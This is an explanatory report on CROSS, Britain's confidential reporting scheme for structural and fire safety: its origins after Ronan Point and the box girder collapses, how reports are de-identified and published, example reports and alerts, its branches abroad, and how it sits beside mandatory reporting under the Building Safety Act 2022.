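# Confidential reporting of structural safety concerns: how CROSS works and whether AI developers could copy it

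## Hidden design errors and the origins of CROSS

CROSS, short for Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures, is a British scheme through which engineers and others who work on buildings and bridges can report safety problems in confidence. It began in 2005 as Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety and took its present name in 2021. A report might describe a design mistake or a structure that behaved unexpectedly. Staff know who sent each report, but they remove names and places before publishing the technical lesson with comments from volunteer experts. Two professional bodies, the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) and the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), have backed the scheme from the start. CROSS exists because engineers have learned much of what they know about failure from collapses, but many mistakes never cause a collapse and leave no public record.

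A latent error is a mistake already built into a structure that has not yet caused a failure. The 1971 building that housed the Hotel New World in Singapore contained several. According to the Standing Committee on Structural Safety's *Seventh Report of the Committee*, which covers the two years to July 1987, the design underestimated the building's own weight. Some columns had a factor of safety, the ratio of strength to load, below 1.0 under the British concrete code. The building still stood for fifteen years. As cracks spread and columns deformed, load passed from the weakest columns to their neighbours, until the whole building collapsed in March 1986, killing 33 people.

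A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The same committee listed a school in Camden, a swimming bath in Edmonton and a polytechnic cafeteria in Plymouth, all of which collapsed when nobody was inside. A precursor is an event or condition that tends to come before a serious failure and could warn of it. The Bridge Owners Forum (2024) gives the examples of a bridge element that fails unexpectedly and a crack that reopens after repair. The terms overlap, because a roof that falls into an empty hall is a near miss for the people who use that hall and a precursor for owners of other halls with the same roof.

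The committee's 2001 report, whose conclusions appear in *SCOSS issues "benchmark" report* (2001), used "latent error" more narrowly, for faults introduced by poor codes, regulations and procurement, and called the slips of designers and site staff "active errors". The wider meaning is more useful here because a designer's miscalculation and a gap in a code can both go unnoticed in a finished building for years.

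### Why a wrong calculation can stand for decades

Engineers size structures for loads that seldom or never occur, such as a floor packed with people, exceptional snow on a roof or a rare storm. Suppose a sound beam can bear 1.5 times its full design load, but an arithmetic error leaves it with half that strength, or 0.75 of the design load. If the everyday load is 0.4 of the design load, the faulty beam still has almost twice the strength it needs on an ordinary day. It will fail only when the load exceeds 0.75 of the design load, which may never happen in the life of the building. Years of good service are therefore weak evidence that a design is right. In 2001 the committee warned that many footbridges might have performed well only because they had never carried more than moderate numbers of pedestrians, and that they could sway strongly from side to side under a denser crowd.

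The faulty part is also usually out of sight, behind plaster or cladding or inside the concrete. Ynysygwas Bridge in West Glamorgan, built in 1951, had beams made of short concrete segments, held together by steel cables that were threaded through ducts and pulled tight. The mortar and grout at the joints gave the cables too little protection, and road salt reached them. In December 1985 the bridge collapsed under its own weight without warning, though nobody was hurt. Inspectors had visited every year for the previous six years, mainly to look for scour by the river, and had reported no rust stains, cracks or sagging. Engineers had also reportedly examined the bridge closely in 1980 and 1981, while nine 50-tonne concrete beams were taken across it.

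The Ynysygwas collapse embarrassed the experts as well as the inspectors. In September 1985, three months before it, the Standing Committee on Structural Safety had concluded in a report that corroding cables were unlikely to cause sudden failure and that a routine inspection would reveal them. Afterwards the committee judged the conditions at Ynysygwas exceptional and kept its general view, but it admitted that it could not explain why nobody had seen the signs.

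Occasionally someone does find the mistake, such as a checker who repeats the calculation or a contractor who opens up a wall. The obvious response is to strengthen the structure and say nothing more. News of an error can start a dispute over who pays, and the committee observed in 2001 that the prospect of disputes or enforcement action often discourages people from releasing information. Knowledge held in only one office can also be lost when that office closes, even if nobody wants to hide it. In the 1980s West Midlands County Council planned to repair the floors of a police car park by gluing steel plates to the concrete, a method the committee distrusted, and to monitor the result. Parliament abolished the council in 1986, and the authority that took over the car park did not know about the risk or the need for monitoring until the committee contacted it.

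### Ronan Point and the box girder bridges

On 16 May 1968 gas leaked into a flat on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a 22-storey tower block in Newham, east London. Building's *What went wrong and why* reports that the public inquiry traced the leak to a faulty nut on a cooker hose. A tenant's match ignited the gas. The block was built from large precast concrete wall and floor panels without a frame of beams and columns, so each wall panel held up what stood above it. The explosion blew out panels in an outside wall. The panels above lost their support and fell, bringing down those below, and the whole south-east corner of the tower collapsed. Four people died, according to Engineer-it's *Structural design failures*.

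The inquiry called this "progressive collapse", in which one part fails, its load or debris brings down the next, and the damage grows out of proportion to the cause. The housing minister, Anthony Greenwood, told Parliament that he accepted the finding that this behaviour was inherent in the design and was not due to bad workmanship (Hansard, 1968). Steel ties across the joints between panels, together with a layout that gave the loads another route to the ground if one panel failed, would have prevented it.

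Nobody had broken a rule, and the local authority had certified that the block met the by-laws then in force. The code that designers used for such blocks dealt mainly with concrete frames cast on site, as Engineer-it explains, and did not cover how panels should connect. A checker who compared the drawings with the code would therefore have passed them. Designers across the country worked from the same code, so other towers had the same weakness. British builders had put up tall panel blocks since 1958. By August 1968 the government had reason to suspect about 50 of them, and in November Greenwood expected to have as many as 200 appraised, though he thought many would prove sound.

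Ronan Point is an awkward founding case for a scheme that collects what individuals already know. A minute to the prime minister that October, held in The National Archives' *Ronan Point collapse*, summarises the inquiry's finding that those concerned with the tall blocks "had not applied their minds" to progressive collapse. If hardly anyone had seen the danger, there was little to report. According to Building, the inquiry referred to "most" structural engineers, so a few may have had doubts, but no such warning appears in the official account.

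Two years later, steel box girder bridges began to collapse. A box girder is a long, hollow beam of welded steel plate that is light for its strength, and bridge designers had adopted it quickly during the 1960s. On 2 June 1970, a 70-metre length of the Cleddau Bridge at Milford Haven in Wales collapsed during construction, killing four workers. On 15 October, a 112-metre span of the West Gate Bridge over the Yarra in Melbourne fell, killing 35 people. Firth, in *Learning from history*, adds the collapse of a bridge over the Rhine near Koblenz, where 12 people died in November 1971.

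The Milford Haven bridge failed when a diaphragm, a plate across the inside of the box above a pier, buckled. According to Engineer-it, the designers' model could not have predicted this and the code did not cover it. Structurae also attributes the failure to the design and the code, but adds that the diaphragm was half the designed thickness, which would make the failure partly a construction error. Either way, the worry was the same as after Ronan Point, that other structures of the same type had the same weakness. In November 1970 the government announced a technical committee, chaired by Alec Merrison, to consider whether the two collapses called for a rethink of how engineers designed and erected such bridges (Hansard, 1970). When the committee's interim rules arrived in July 1971, ministers partly closed 42 box girder bridges and held up work on 61 more while engineers rechecked the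 designs. Peter Walker, the environment secretary, described the danger to bridges already in use as "very slight" (Hansard, 1971).

The Merrison Committee's lasting remedy was the independent check. Engineers with no part in the design would review it, and others would review the contractor's method of erecting the bridge. Such a check can catch errors in the bridge under review, but it does not inform other design offices of what the checker found.

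How much the profession learned from each disaster depended on what reached the public record. *Contractual lessons from construction failures* (Charrett, 2009) reports that the Royal Commission on West Gate sat for 80 days, heard 52 witnesses and considered 319 exhibits. Milford Haven had nothing comparable. In a discussion published in the journal of the Institution of Structural Engineers, J. G. M. Wood, a fellow of the institution, complained that "the Milford Haven collapse is not on the record." Taken literally that is too strong, since Merrison's committee did name a cause. Wood also said that Alastair Walker, an engineer, used Victorian structures as examples in a paper on what was going wrong with box girders, because the owner or designer of a modern bridge might have sued him.

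### From SCOSS to CROSS

In March 1976 the presidents of the two institutions set up the Standing Committee on Structural Safety, or SCOSS, to keep the safety of British structures under continuing review. According to Designing Buildings' *About Structural-Safety*, the committee aimed to "identify in advance" the trends that might lead to trouble. CROSS's own histories trace the committee to the earlier disasters. Soane's *CROSS Update* calls Ronan Point the "Catalyst for SCOSS", and International Fire and Safety Journal's *CROSS UK marks 20 years of confidential safety reporting* repeats CROSS's account that the box girder failures also contributed. These are recollections from decades later, and the committee first met eight years after Ronan Point, but its task fits them well, because finding an error that many designers were making at once required someone to look across the whole industry.

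SCOSS worked from publicly available technical journals, court cases and inquiry findings. In its first decade it took up nearly 60 topics. It used reported figures to show that vehicles struck British bridges 400 to 500 times a year, and that about 20 of these impacts were hard enough to derail a train. It had raised the problem with the transport secretary in 1978. It also summarised the Singapore inquiry for British readers, and after Ynysygwas it urged that the findings be sent to every bridge owner in case there was a similar bridge that nobody had identified.

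Public sources, though, miss the mistakes that engineers find and correct within days. Inquiries follow collapses, usually fatal ones, court cases follow disputes that the parties could not settle, and journal articles need authors willing to sign them. The committee also failed to get detailed records when it studied accidents on building sites in the 1980s, partly because the Health and Safety Executive, the government's safety regulator, kept its records confidential.

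In its 2001 report, the committee told engineers that they had a duty to publish any structural behaviour not seen before, "whether failure has occurred or not". But it acknowledged that fear of disputes and enforcement kept people quiet, and a duty to publish under one's own name does nothing to reduce that fear. In the report's last conclusion, the committee asked whether a confidential reporting system would be useful and whether anyone would use it. Alastair Soane (2020), the first director of CROSS, later wrote in *CROSS* that the committee knew that many events "did not reach their ears" and set up the scheme to capture engineers' personal and unpublished experience.

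SCOSS ran the pilot, which opened in 2005 with money from the two institutions, the Health and Safety Executive, the Department of Trade and Industry and the Scottish Executive. (SCOSS was founded in 1976, which ICE's *Learning from failure* mistakenly gives as the founding year of CROSS.) John Carpenter, the secretary of SCOSS, helped to start the scheme, according to Soane. At the launch, he said in New Steel Construction's *Confidential reporting scheme will help air structural safety concerns* that CROSS was not a "whistle-blowing" scheme. It would name no reporter, firm or project, and it would refuse anonymous contributions. If a concern recurred, or a pattern seemed to be emerging, the committee would decide whether to warn the industry. *Scheme aims to improve structural safety* (2005), a notice of the launch, gave a more ambitious aim, to reduce the risk of another Ronan Point or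 another collapse like the one at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris.

Soane has described the purpose of CROSS as openness, with engineers able to report without fear of reprisal, as people in aviation already could. In IStructE's *A milestone for CROSS*, he recalled that it started as a six-month trial and that "we had no idea if the project would take off". The first newsletter came out in November 2005, with brief comments on a number of short reports. Its headings were near misses, collapses, design issues, building control, engineers on site, and fixings. By the fiftieth issue, in 2018, the topics had hardly changed. Soane took this as a sign that engineers must keep relearning the same lessons, but it could equally mean that the newsletters had not stopped the mistakes.

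In his talks Soane draws safety as a pyramid, with the few deaths at the top, injuries and incidents below them, and a broad layer of precursors further down. The diagram comes from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. SCOSS had worked near the top of the pyramid, and CROSS was meant to reach the precursors. Soane notes that many of its most useful reports come from inside organisations where someone has already solved a problem. The engineer who fixed it knows what was wrong and how it happened, but has little to gain by telling anyone outside the firm. Engineers elsewhere may be working from the same design code or fitting the same product without knowing about the problem. CROSS tries to pass that knowledge on to them before they repeat the mistake.

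## How CROSS turns a report into a published lesson

Anyone in the building and civil engineering industry can report a problem to CROSS, even years after the event, by filling in a form on its website with their name, contact details and an account of what happened. Before the 2021 relaunch, IStructE told its members that staff needed names to verify reports and ask follow-up questions. Designing Buildings similarly explains that CROSS refuses anonymous reports because it can't verify their contents or advise the sender if the danger is urgent.

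### From the form to the website

Under the original rules, only the director of CROSS saw a reporter's personal details or anything that could identify a project or product. A small group now handles this information. In Seymour's 2022 interview *Checkpoint for risk*, Neil Gibbins, the scheme's lead fire safety consultant, called its members "Designated Persons" and said that nobody else knows who the reporter is or which building the report concerns. A group can carry on when one member falls ill or retires, but reporters must trust several people, some of whom they may never have met.

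Designated staff sort the incoming reports and remove everything that could identify the reporter, the building or the project (Gibbins, 2021, *Sharing structural and fire safety intelligence*). Glenn Bell, the founder of the American branch, CROSS-US, writes in *Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety* that a director there first deletes the reporter's name and then anything that could reveal the project or the companies on it.

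Removing only the reporter's name would protect few people. If a report described cracks in the roof of a particular school, anyone who had worked there could probably guess which of two or three engineers had inspected it. The 2005 launch notice, *Scheme aims to improve structural safety*, therefore promised to remove the employer and location as well. IStructE listed relations with co-workers, client loyalty and insurance among the concerns that confidentiality should address, and a client that recognised its building in a newsletter would soon ask who had reported it. Staff also edit the wording, so a reporter need not write well, and label each report by type of event.

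The edited version then goes to a panel of experts, who are all volunteers, according to International Fire and Safety Journal. Some may work for the reporter's competitors or clients, which is a good reason to keep names from them. CROSS now has two panels because it also covers fire safety. After a fire killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower in London in 2017, a government review led by Judith Hackitt recommended extending the scheme beyond structures. ICE and IStructE appoint the structural panel, and the Institution of Fire Engineers appoints the fire panel.

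Bell writes that panel members first judge the quality and truthfulness of a report and then work out its lessons. They can only partly judge its truthfulness because, without the building's name, they cannot visit the building, ask for the drawings or hear the designer's side. They can still tell whether the account makes technical sense, and the staff can ask the reporter further questions.

A legal review follows the panel's comments. Hazards Forum (2025) also gives this order. The obvious danger is a libel claim, because CROSS publishes criticism of work by engineers who are still in practice, and a firm that recognised itself could object even if no name appeared. Fear of such a claim reportedly kept modern bridges out of Alastair Walker's paper on box girders.

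As a last check, CROSS asks the reporter to approve the text before publishing it. Reporters can catch technical errors introduced in editing, and they are the people most likely to notice an identifying detail that the staff missed, such as an odd repair that everyone on the site would remember.

CROSS has to keep the reporter's contact details until that check is over. According to Bell, the scheme discards identifying information once the analysis is ready. IStructE promised British reporters only that their personal information would remain confidential. Deletion protects reporters better, because nobody can leak a deleted name, steal it or demand it in court. But it also prevents staff from ringing the reporter when a similar case arrives a year later.

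### Report 886: a floor with half its steel

One of the scheme's 2020 reports, number 886, concerned a concrete floor in a large private house. Building Engineer's *Cross Report* reprints it. A wall on the upper storey did not stand directly above a wall on the storey below, so the floor between them, known as a transfer slab, had to carry the upper wall's weight sideways to the floor's supports. The upper wall was made of blockwork, which is strong when squeezed but weak when stretched, so nobody should have counted on it to span a gap as a beam does.

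The designers modelled the structure with finite element software, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates how forces pass between them. They entered the blockwork wall as a thin sheet of concrete. *What we're learning from CROSS* (2025), by Livesey, the scheme's head of operations, adds that they did this to save time. They should have entered the wall as a row of separate columns, hinged at top and bottom, because such columns can only pass weight downwards.

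The designers then exported the slab to a second, two-dimensional program to calculate how far it would sag and how much steel it needed. The transfer turned the concrete wall into a line across the slab with the same stiffness as the wall, which in effect added a non-existent beam one storey deep. A beam's stiffness in bending grows with the cube of its depth, so a concrete wall 2.5 metres high is about a thousand times as stiff as a strip of 25-centimetre slab of the same width. (These dimensions are illustrative.) With the beam supporting it, the slab hardly bent in the program and seemed to need little steel.

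Builders cast the slab with about half the steel it needed for its full design load. The software had treated a blockwork wall as a beam, and the error came to light when the wall later cracked badly. Workers had been about to spread a 75-millimetre screed, a layer of mortar that levels a floor. It would have added roughly 150 kilograms per square metre and used up part of whatever margin remained. They propped the slab and later fitted a heavy steel beam beneath the wall, which meant taking down ceilings and rerouting pipes and cables.

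The reporter recommended that whoever checks such a model should ask for a labelled three-dimensional view, in which a storey-deep beam would be hard to miss. The panel thought the model too elaborate for an essentially simple job and wanted designers to test every computer result against a rough calculation. A quick look at the stresses in the wall would have shown figures that made no sense for masonry. The panel also warned that designers who model a floor of separate concrete planks as one solid sheet make a related mistake, because they underestimate the load on the beams below. It was "disturbing", the panel said, that nobody in the office or on site had thought the sparse steel looked odd.

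Some of the comments are conditional because the panel knew so little about the house. The panel wrote that the rough check "appears not to have happened", and that a detailed model would have been more justified if the slab had large openings, which it evidently could not tell. The published text also leaves out the place, date, designer, contractor, dimensions and who paid for the repair. It begins with the reporter's organisation coming across the problem, so a reader cannot know whether that organisation made the mistake, was checking another firm's work or had come to look at the cracks. This vagueness probably protects the reporter as much as leaving out their name does.

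The report also omits the names of the two programs, so engineers who use the same pair cannot tell from it that their software converts walls in this way and have to recognise the danger from the description. The advice does apply to any program. A later reporter, in Building Engineer's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling*, had seen only one system that might represent a masonry wall properly, and suggested that designers who were unsure of their software should enter such walls simply as loads.

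Computer models of structures other than houses can also include false supports. Report 989, in Livesey's slides *Safety Report Examples*, concerns a brick retaining wall 1.8 metres high. The designer had modelled a panel of the wall as rigidly fixed along three sides, but the drawings showed movement joints every 4.5 metres. These joints are deliberate gaps, so the sides of each panel had no support.

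### Reports, newsletters and the database

Every published report now has the same layout, according to Livesey. It opens with a sentence or two that let a busy reader decide whether to go on. Lessons for particular groups, such as engineers, clients or contractors, come next, followed by the edited account and the panel's commentary. Staff may combine submissions. Seymour mentions that CROSS published two reports on badly detailed fire barriers as a single report. One was about fitting insulating slabs, and the other was about a material that swells in heat.

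CROSS emails subscribers a selection of reports in its free quarterly newsletter, so they learn about problems they were not looking for. One recent issue covered fire spreading unseen through a modular building and hinges that might fail on windows in tall blocks. CWCT, a technical body for windows and cladding, recommended that issue to its readers.

An engineer with a particular question can instead search CROSS's free database of more than 1,000 reports by keyword. ENR reported in 2019 that CROSS had published 859 reports, split equally between design, construction and the life of the finished structure. This split is weak evidence of where mistakes usually happen. Soane's *Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety* (2020) cautions that the statistics may not represent the industry, because many events go unreported.

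Some reports also appear in magazines. *The Structural Engineer* reprinted report 886 in October 2024 as CROSS's *Unconservative design of flat slab due to software modelling issues* (2024). The magazine's September 2026 issue included CROSS's *Potential misapplication of shear enhancement in crane base design guidance* (2026), about a worked example in published guidance on crane foundations. Shear enhancement is extra strength that designers may count on when a load sits close to a support, and the reporter feared that the example used it where it did not apply. An error in guidance can spread to the designs that follow it, as the gap in the code did before Ronan Point.

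A safety alert is a short published warning about one hazard, with advice on what to check or change. A report starts from one person's account, but an alert may draw on a trend across several reports or on an accident already in the news, according to IStructE's current page on CROSS. Before the 2021 relaunch, SCOSS issued the alerts, including one in May 2019 on RAAC, a lightweight concrete used in the roofs of schools and hospitals.

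### The alert on glass balustrades

In March 2019 a glass panel in a balustrade at a Manchester school failed, and a pupil fell through the gap onto concrete, suffering minor injuries. That December, SCOSS issued an eight-page alert with the relevant regulations at the back. The committee wrote it mainly for owners of buildings with glass barriers, but also for architects, contractors and maintenance firms. NHS Wales Shared Services Partnership's *SCOSS Alert* (2020) reproduces it in full.

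SCOSS described two ways a glass barrier can fail. In the first, the pane slips out of its fixings. Some installers hold a pane only by clamps on its two upright edges, so only friction stops it from sliding down. If the clamps loosen, or their rubber pads relax with age, the pane slips under its own weight and may touch metal or concrete and shatter, or drop out whole. The British Standard for barriers, BS 6180, calls for clips around the edge of a panel, no more than 600 millimetres apart. SCOSS took this to mean clips on all the edges, which would prevent the glass from sliding out.

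The other danger is that a barrier made from a single sheet of toughened glass can break and leave a hole. Toughened glass counts as "safety glass" because it breaks into small pieces that are less likely to cut people. It can also pass the standard's test for a person stumbling against it, since a sheet of the right thickness should withstand that impact. But it sometimes breaks for other reasons, even spontaneously. Laminated glass, in which a plastic layer bonds two or more panes together, can stay in place after it cracks if the fixings are suitable. SCOSS therefore preferred laminated glass wherever somebody could fall a significant distance.

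CROSS had published confidential report 741, on free-standing glass balustrades, in January 2019, two months before the accident in Manchester. SCOSS did not give the cause of the school failure or connect it with the report, so the timing alone does not show that a warning was ignored. The committee cited both the report and the failure as evidence that builders often put up balustrades with too little thought about safety.

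Much of the advice covers who is responsible for what. A competent person should assess the risks early, and nobody should pass that job down to a supplier or installer. The designer must know about any later change to the barrier or the structure behind it. Clamps that rely on friction need tests or calculations to justify them. Once the barrier is in use, the owner should have it inspected regularly for slipped or chipped glass and loose fixings. SCOSS also suggested briefing caretakers and security guards to look out for damage.

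SCOSS could not resolve every difficulty it raised. England's fire rules, explained in a government circular in November 2018, allowed only non-combustible materials in balconies and certain other attachments to the outside of buildings. Ordinary laminated glass failed the fire test because it contains plastic that burns, while toughened glass might meet the fire rule and still let somebody fall. The committee advised designers to discuss the matter with the local building control authority.

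The SCOSS alert had no legal force, and it carried a disclaimer that readers should take professional advice before acting on it. Other bodies could back it with their own authority. In July 2020, for example, NHS Wales Shared Services Partnership sent it to the heads of Welsh health boards and trusts with an instruction to begin action as soon as possible. The Department for Education had already tightened its specification for school balustrades in May 2019, seven months before the alert appeared, so the alert could not have prompted that change.

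### What CROSS leaves to others

CROSS does not investigate what reporters tell it. A published report may draw its lesson from one person's account, with technical comments from people who have never seen the structure. A court or insurer should therefore not read it as a finding of fact. CROSS also does not decide who was to blame or who should pay.

CROSS has no power over a dangerous building either. IStructE told engineers with an urgent concern to go first to the organisation responsible and to their own line manager. If that failed, they should tell the regulator (possibly the Health and Safety Executive or the local authority) and consider giving their names openly. If somebody had reported the slab in the private house before it was propped, CROSS could have told them whom to call but could not have ordered the props. Readers of the published version could not have helped, because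 they would not have known which house it was.

When Engineering New Zealand (2020) began promoting CROSS in New Zealand, it also said that its code of ethics still requires engineers to resolve a problem or take it to a regulator, even if they have reported it to CROSS.

### The schemes abroad

The Australasian branch, CROSS-AUS, opened first. Faith Wainwright, then president of IStructE, launched it at a conference in Adelaide in September 2018, and New Zealand joined two years later. Engineers Australia, Engineering New Zealand and New Zealand's Structural Engineering Society support it, and Engineering New Zealand does so by promoting it to members. The branch kept the British format of confidential reports with expert comments. By its second year, it had published 24 reports and four newsletters, according to *create*, the magazine of Engineers Australia. Its mailing list had more than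 600 subscribers, and its director, Mike Fordyce, said finding more was still one of the main challenges.

In the United States, the Structural Engineering Institute, part of the American Society of Civil Engineers, runs the scheme. Bell began looking for an organization to host it in 2017. The institute gave $10,000 for a website, which opened on 1 July 2019, and the first report arrived ten days later. A volunteer executive committee manages CROSS-US and answers to the institute's governors. Bell hoped that government agencies would eventually sponsor it, as the Health and Safety Executive does in Britain.

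Bell's branch also changed who handles the names. One of two directors receives each new report and removes the identifying details before the rest of the panel sees it. Both directors sit on the panel, so in America a director who knows the source may take part in the technical discussion. The other members include engineers, lawyers and an official who works with building codes. ENR quotes Bell as expecting to "alert the appropriate authorities" if the reports showed a worrying trend.

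Press coverage of the American launch did not clearly distinguish confidential reports from anonymous ones. ENR wrote that CROSS-US allowed both, and Building Design + Construction's *ASCE group unveils structural safety database* (2019) spoke of "anonymously filed reports". Even Bell wrote of people "reporting anonymously", although his article describes a director deleting their names.

There is much less evidence of the branches planned for southern Africa and Germany. Bell counted South Africa among the working schemes in 2019 and expected Germany to follow later that year. A map in Soane's slides from January 2020 shows both. IStructE and ICE now list branches only in the United States and Australasia, and Soane named only the American society and Engineers Australia when he thanked the scheme's overseas partners in 2025. The southern African branch had therefore probably closed or become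 inactive by 2026, and the German one may never have opened.

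## Confidential reports compared with anonymous, mandatory and whistleblowing reports

The main kinds of safety report differ in who knows the reporter's identity, whether the law requires the report, and whether the report can lead to action against a person or firm.

CROSS collects confidential reports and publishes the lessons from them. It knows who each reporter is but tells nobody else. An anonymous report does not identify the reporter, even to the organisation that receives it. A mandatory report is one that the law requires certain people to make, usually to a regulator. Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing to someone who can act against those responsible, such as an employer, a regulator or the police.

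| Kind of report | Who knows the reporter | Legal duty to report | Action against someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential, as at CROSS | Only the receiving body | No | No, because the published lesson names nobody |
| Anonymous | Nobody | No | Possible, but hard to pursue without a witness |
| Mandatory | The regulator, and usually the organisation concerned | Yes | Possible, within legal limits |
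| Whistleblowing | Usually whoever receives the disclosure | Usually not | Yes, and often that is the aim |

Some schemes fit more than one row. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) treats its mandatory reports confidentially, and a whistleblower can send an unsigned letter. An engineer can also use two channels for the same problem, telling the regulator about a dangerous building and CROSS about the design mistake behind it.

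### Why CROSS asks for a name

CROSS has refused anonymous reports since its launch in 2005, saying that its staff cannot verify them or advise the senders. CIRAS, an independent, not-for-profit safety hotline for British transport that started in 1996, has the same rule and explains its reasons in more detail.

A caller to CIRAS speaks to a trained analyst, who asks about the hazard and anything that might identify the caller. The analyst then writes up the concern for the company responsible, which may not be the caller's employer. Member companies commit to investigate and respond, according to CIRAS's *Make the right call and report it*. The analyst passes on the response, and the caller can challenge it without the company learning who they are. After closing the case, CIRAS destroys the caller's details. CIRAS argues that an anonymous reporter gets none of this, because nobody can call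 back with a question or an answer.

CIRAS asks a particular company to deal with a particular hazard, which CROSS does not do. Like CROSS, it doesn't pursue people. If a concern is about an individual, CIRAS directs the caller to a whistleblowing service or another channel inside the organisation.

Follow-up questions matter at least as much to CROSS, whose panel never sees the structure. The report on the private house described a floor with half the steel it needed. If that report had been anonymous, staff could not have asked whether the sender had seen the computer model or was guessing from the cracked wall, or whether anyone had propped the floor. Without answers, the panel could hardly have explained the software error, which was the useful part. A name also lets staff check that the sender is an engineer who could have known these things and not, say, a competitor with a grudge.

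The argument for anonymous reporting is that some people will speak only if nobody knows who they are. First-time reporters to a confidential scheme have to trust its staff with their names without having dealt with them before. Someone whose job depends on one employer may not want to do that, particularly in a profession where the staff may know the employer. CROSS cannot count the reports it loses this way, because it has no record of people who decide not to report.

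It is now also possible to question an anonymous reporter. *How does anonymous messaging work?*, a college's guide to reporting unacceptable behaviour, describes a system in which the reporter uses a code to log in and exchange messages with an adviser, who never learns the reporter's name. CROSS could use such a system to ask technical questions and get the reporter's approval of the final text. But a reporter who lost the code could not continue the conversation, and staff who realised that a building was dangerous could not telephone the reporter, who might not log in again for a week.

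The Guildhall School of Music & Drama takes anonymous disclosures but has no way to reply to them. It uses them to spot broad patterns, such as a need for training, but says they are unlikely to lead to a formal investigation. That would be a serious limitation for a disciplinary office, but it matters less to CROSS, which looks for patterns and does not investigate. Neither college deals with engineering, so their practice cannot show that more engineers would come forward if CROSS accepted anonymous reports. But it suggests that the 2005 ban made more sense when the alternative was an unsigned letter. A scheme starting now could ask for names but still accept anonymous messages, and publish only those that its experts could assess without knowing the source.

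### When removing the name is not enough

De-identification, the removal of names and other identifying details, is hardest when few people could have written the report. CIRAS faces this problem because its reports go to the company, where managers know who works which shift and who has been complaining. Its analysts leave out job titles and name a location only if enough staff work there to hide the reporter, though CIRAS gives no minimum number.

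Details in a report can together narrow down who wrote it, even if none would identify the reporter alone. Suppose one of the 200 people who work at a depot reports a faulty lifting jack. If only 24 of them use the jacks, naming the depot and the equipment leaves 24 possible reporters. If the report adds that the jack slipped at night, and only six of the 24 work nights, six remain. If it also gives the date, and only two of those six were on duty then, a manager who guesses between them has an even chance of being right. Leaving out the date and the shift brings the number back to 24, and the company can still act by checking every jack in the depot.

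Even 24 may be too few, because managers can use what else they know to guess who called. If one of the 24 complained to a supervisor about the jack last week, that person is the obvious suspect. CIRAS strongly advises callers not to tell anyone that they have contacted it, but it can't undo a complaint they have already made. A manager who has narrowed the list to two people may also treat both badly, including the one who never called.

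For these reasons, no fixed minimum could make a report safe. A scheme should sometimes refuse a report. CIRAS, for example, tells callers where else to go if it cannot guarantee their confidentiality.

CROSS has an easier task in one respect, because its staff can nearly always leave out the location. An engineer in Leeds can learn from a mistake without knowing that it happened in Bristol. But people who worked on the project may still recognise an unusual fault. Removing the firm's name also does little to hide its identity if only three firms in the country do that kind of work. This problem would be worse in AI, where only a handful of companies develop the most advanced systems.

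### The British arrangement after Grenfell

*Building a Safer Future*, the final report of Judith Hackitt's Independent Review of Building Regulations and Fire Safety, was published in 2018, the year after the Grenfell Tower fire. It found no coherent way to report problems while a tall residential building was being built or in use. Reporting to CROSS was voluntary, and Hackitt took its steady flow of reports as a sign that engineers found it relevant. But it depended on a skilled professional recognising a problem and choosing to report it. She also saw little evidence that anyone analysed the reports systematically for patterns that needed formal follow-up.

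The other model was civil aviation, where senior people in an organisation must report incidents and near misses. They are not blamed for reporting, but they can be penalised for failing to report. Hackitt wanted the same system for residential buildings of ten storeys or more, of which there were an estimated 2,000 to 3,000. She argued that reporting should be mandatory because poor work on these buildings was so hazardous and it was so important to catch deliberate corner-cutting.

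Recommendation 1.4c was that "for all other buildings" the government should extend and strengthen CROSS to cover all engineering safety concerns, with a formal review at least once a year. The annual review addressed Hackitt's complaint about analysis, because CROSS would at least have to look at its reports together each year to account for them.

The housing ministry increased the scheme's funding in 2020, according to Designing Buildings' *Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures UK*, and CROSS formally added fire safety in 2021. Gibbins points out that CROSS had always received some reports in which structural and fire problems overlapped, so the change was smaller than it sounds. IStructE's chief executive, Martin Powell, said in the institution's *CROSS expands its remit to include reporting on fire safety* that the "acid test" would be whether the industry contributed reports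 and used them.

Parliament then required the building safety regulator, under section 8 of the Building Safety Act 2022, to arrange for someone to set up and run a "voluntary occurrence reporting system". The section defines this as a system that helps people volunteer information about building safety to whoever runs it. It came fully into force on 1 April 2023, and CROSS-UK became the interim operator that month.

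The Health and Safety Executive, then the regulator, appointed CROSS-UK in July 2025 after a competitive tender, and the appointment runs until at least 2028. IStructE's *CROSS-UK named as the official Voluntary Occurrence Reporting System for building safety* (2025) stresses that the system must be independent of both the regulator and government. The appointment formally covers England, but the Scottish and Welsh governments agreed that the system could also operate in Scotland and Wales. It does not cover Northern Ireland.

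Mandatory occurrence reporting runs alongside confidential reporting for higher-risk buildings in England. These include residential buildings of at least seven storeys, a lower threshold than Hackitt had proposed. According to the government's guidance *Submitting mandatory occurrence notices and reports*, the principal designer and principal contractor, the firms in charge of the design and the building work, must report during construction and major alterations. After people move in, the duty falls on the "accountable persons", broadly the owners or managers responsible for the structure and shared areas. An accountable person who fails to report without a reasonable excuse commits an offence under section 87 of the Building Safety Act 2022.

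According to the Built Environment Journal, the duty covers only structural and fire incidents that, if not put right, would probably put a significant number of people at risk of death or injury. The private house with the weak floor was far too small to count, however bad the mistake. A loose pane in a glass balustrade usually threatens one person at a time, so it might not qualify even in a tower block. CROSS takes reports about both, and it can also take reports about higher-risk buildings, since section 8 does not limit the voluntary system to other buildings. The firm responsible for a higher-risk building must still tell the regulator.

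The Building Safety Act 2022 gives more explicit protection to people it compels to report than to volunteers. As enacted, section 87(7) prevents prosecutors from using the information in an accountable person's mandatory report as evidence against that person. The exceptions are prosecutions for failing to report, misleading the regulator or perverting the course of justice, and some cases where the person later gives evidence that contradicts the report. The rule covers only criminal proceedings, and prosecutors can still build a case from other evidence. It is therefore much weaker than a full safe harbour, which would protect people who report promptly and honestly from penalties.

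Section 8 gives voluntary reporters no protection. It does not stop an employer from punishing someone who tells CROSS about a mistake, or a client from suing them. CROSS also cannot offer the limited immunity from penalties that American pilots can gain by reporting. Reporters therefore depend on the scheme keeping their names secret.

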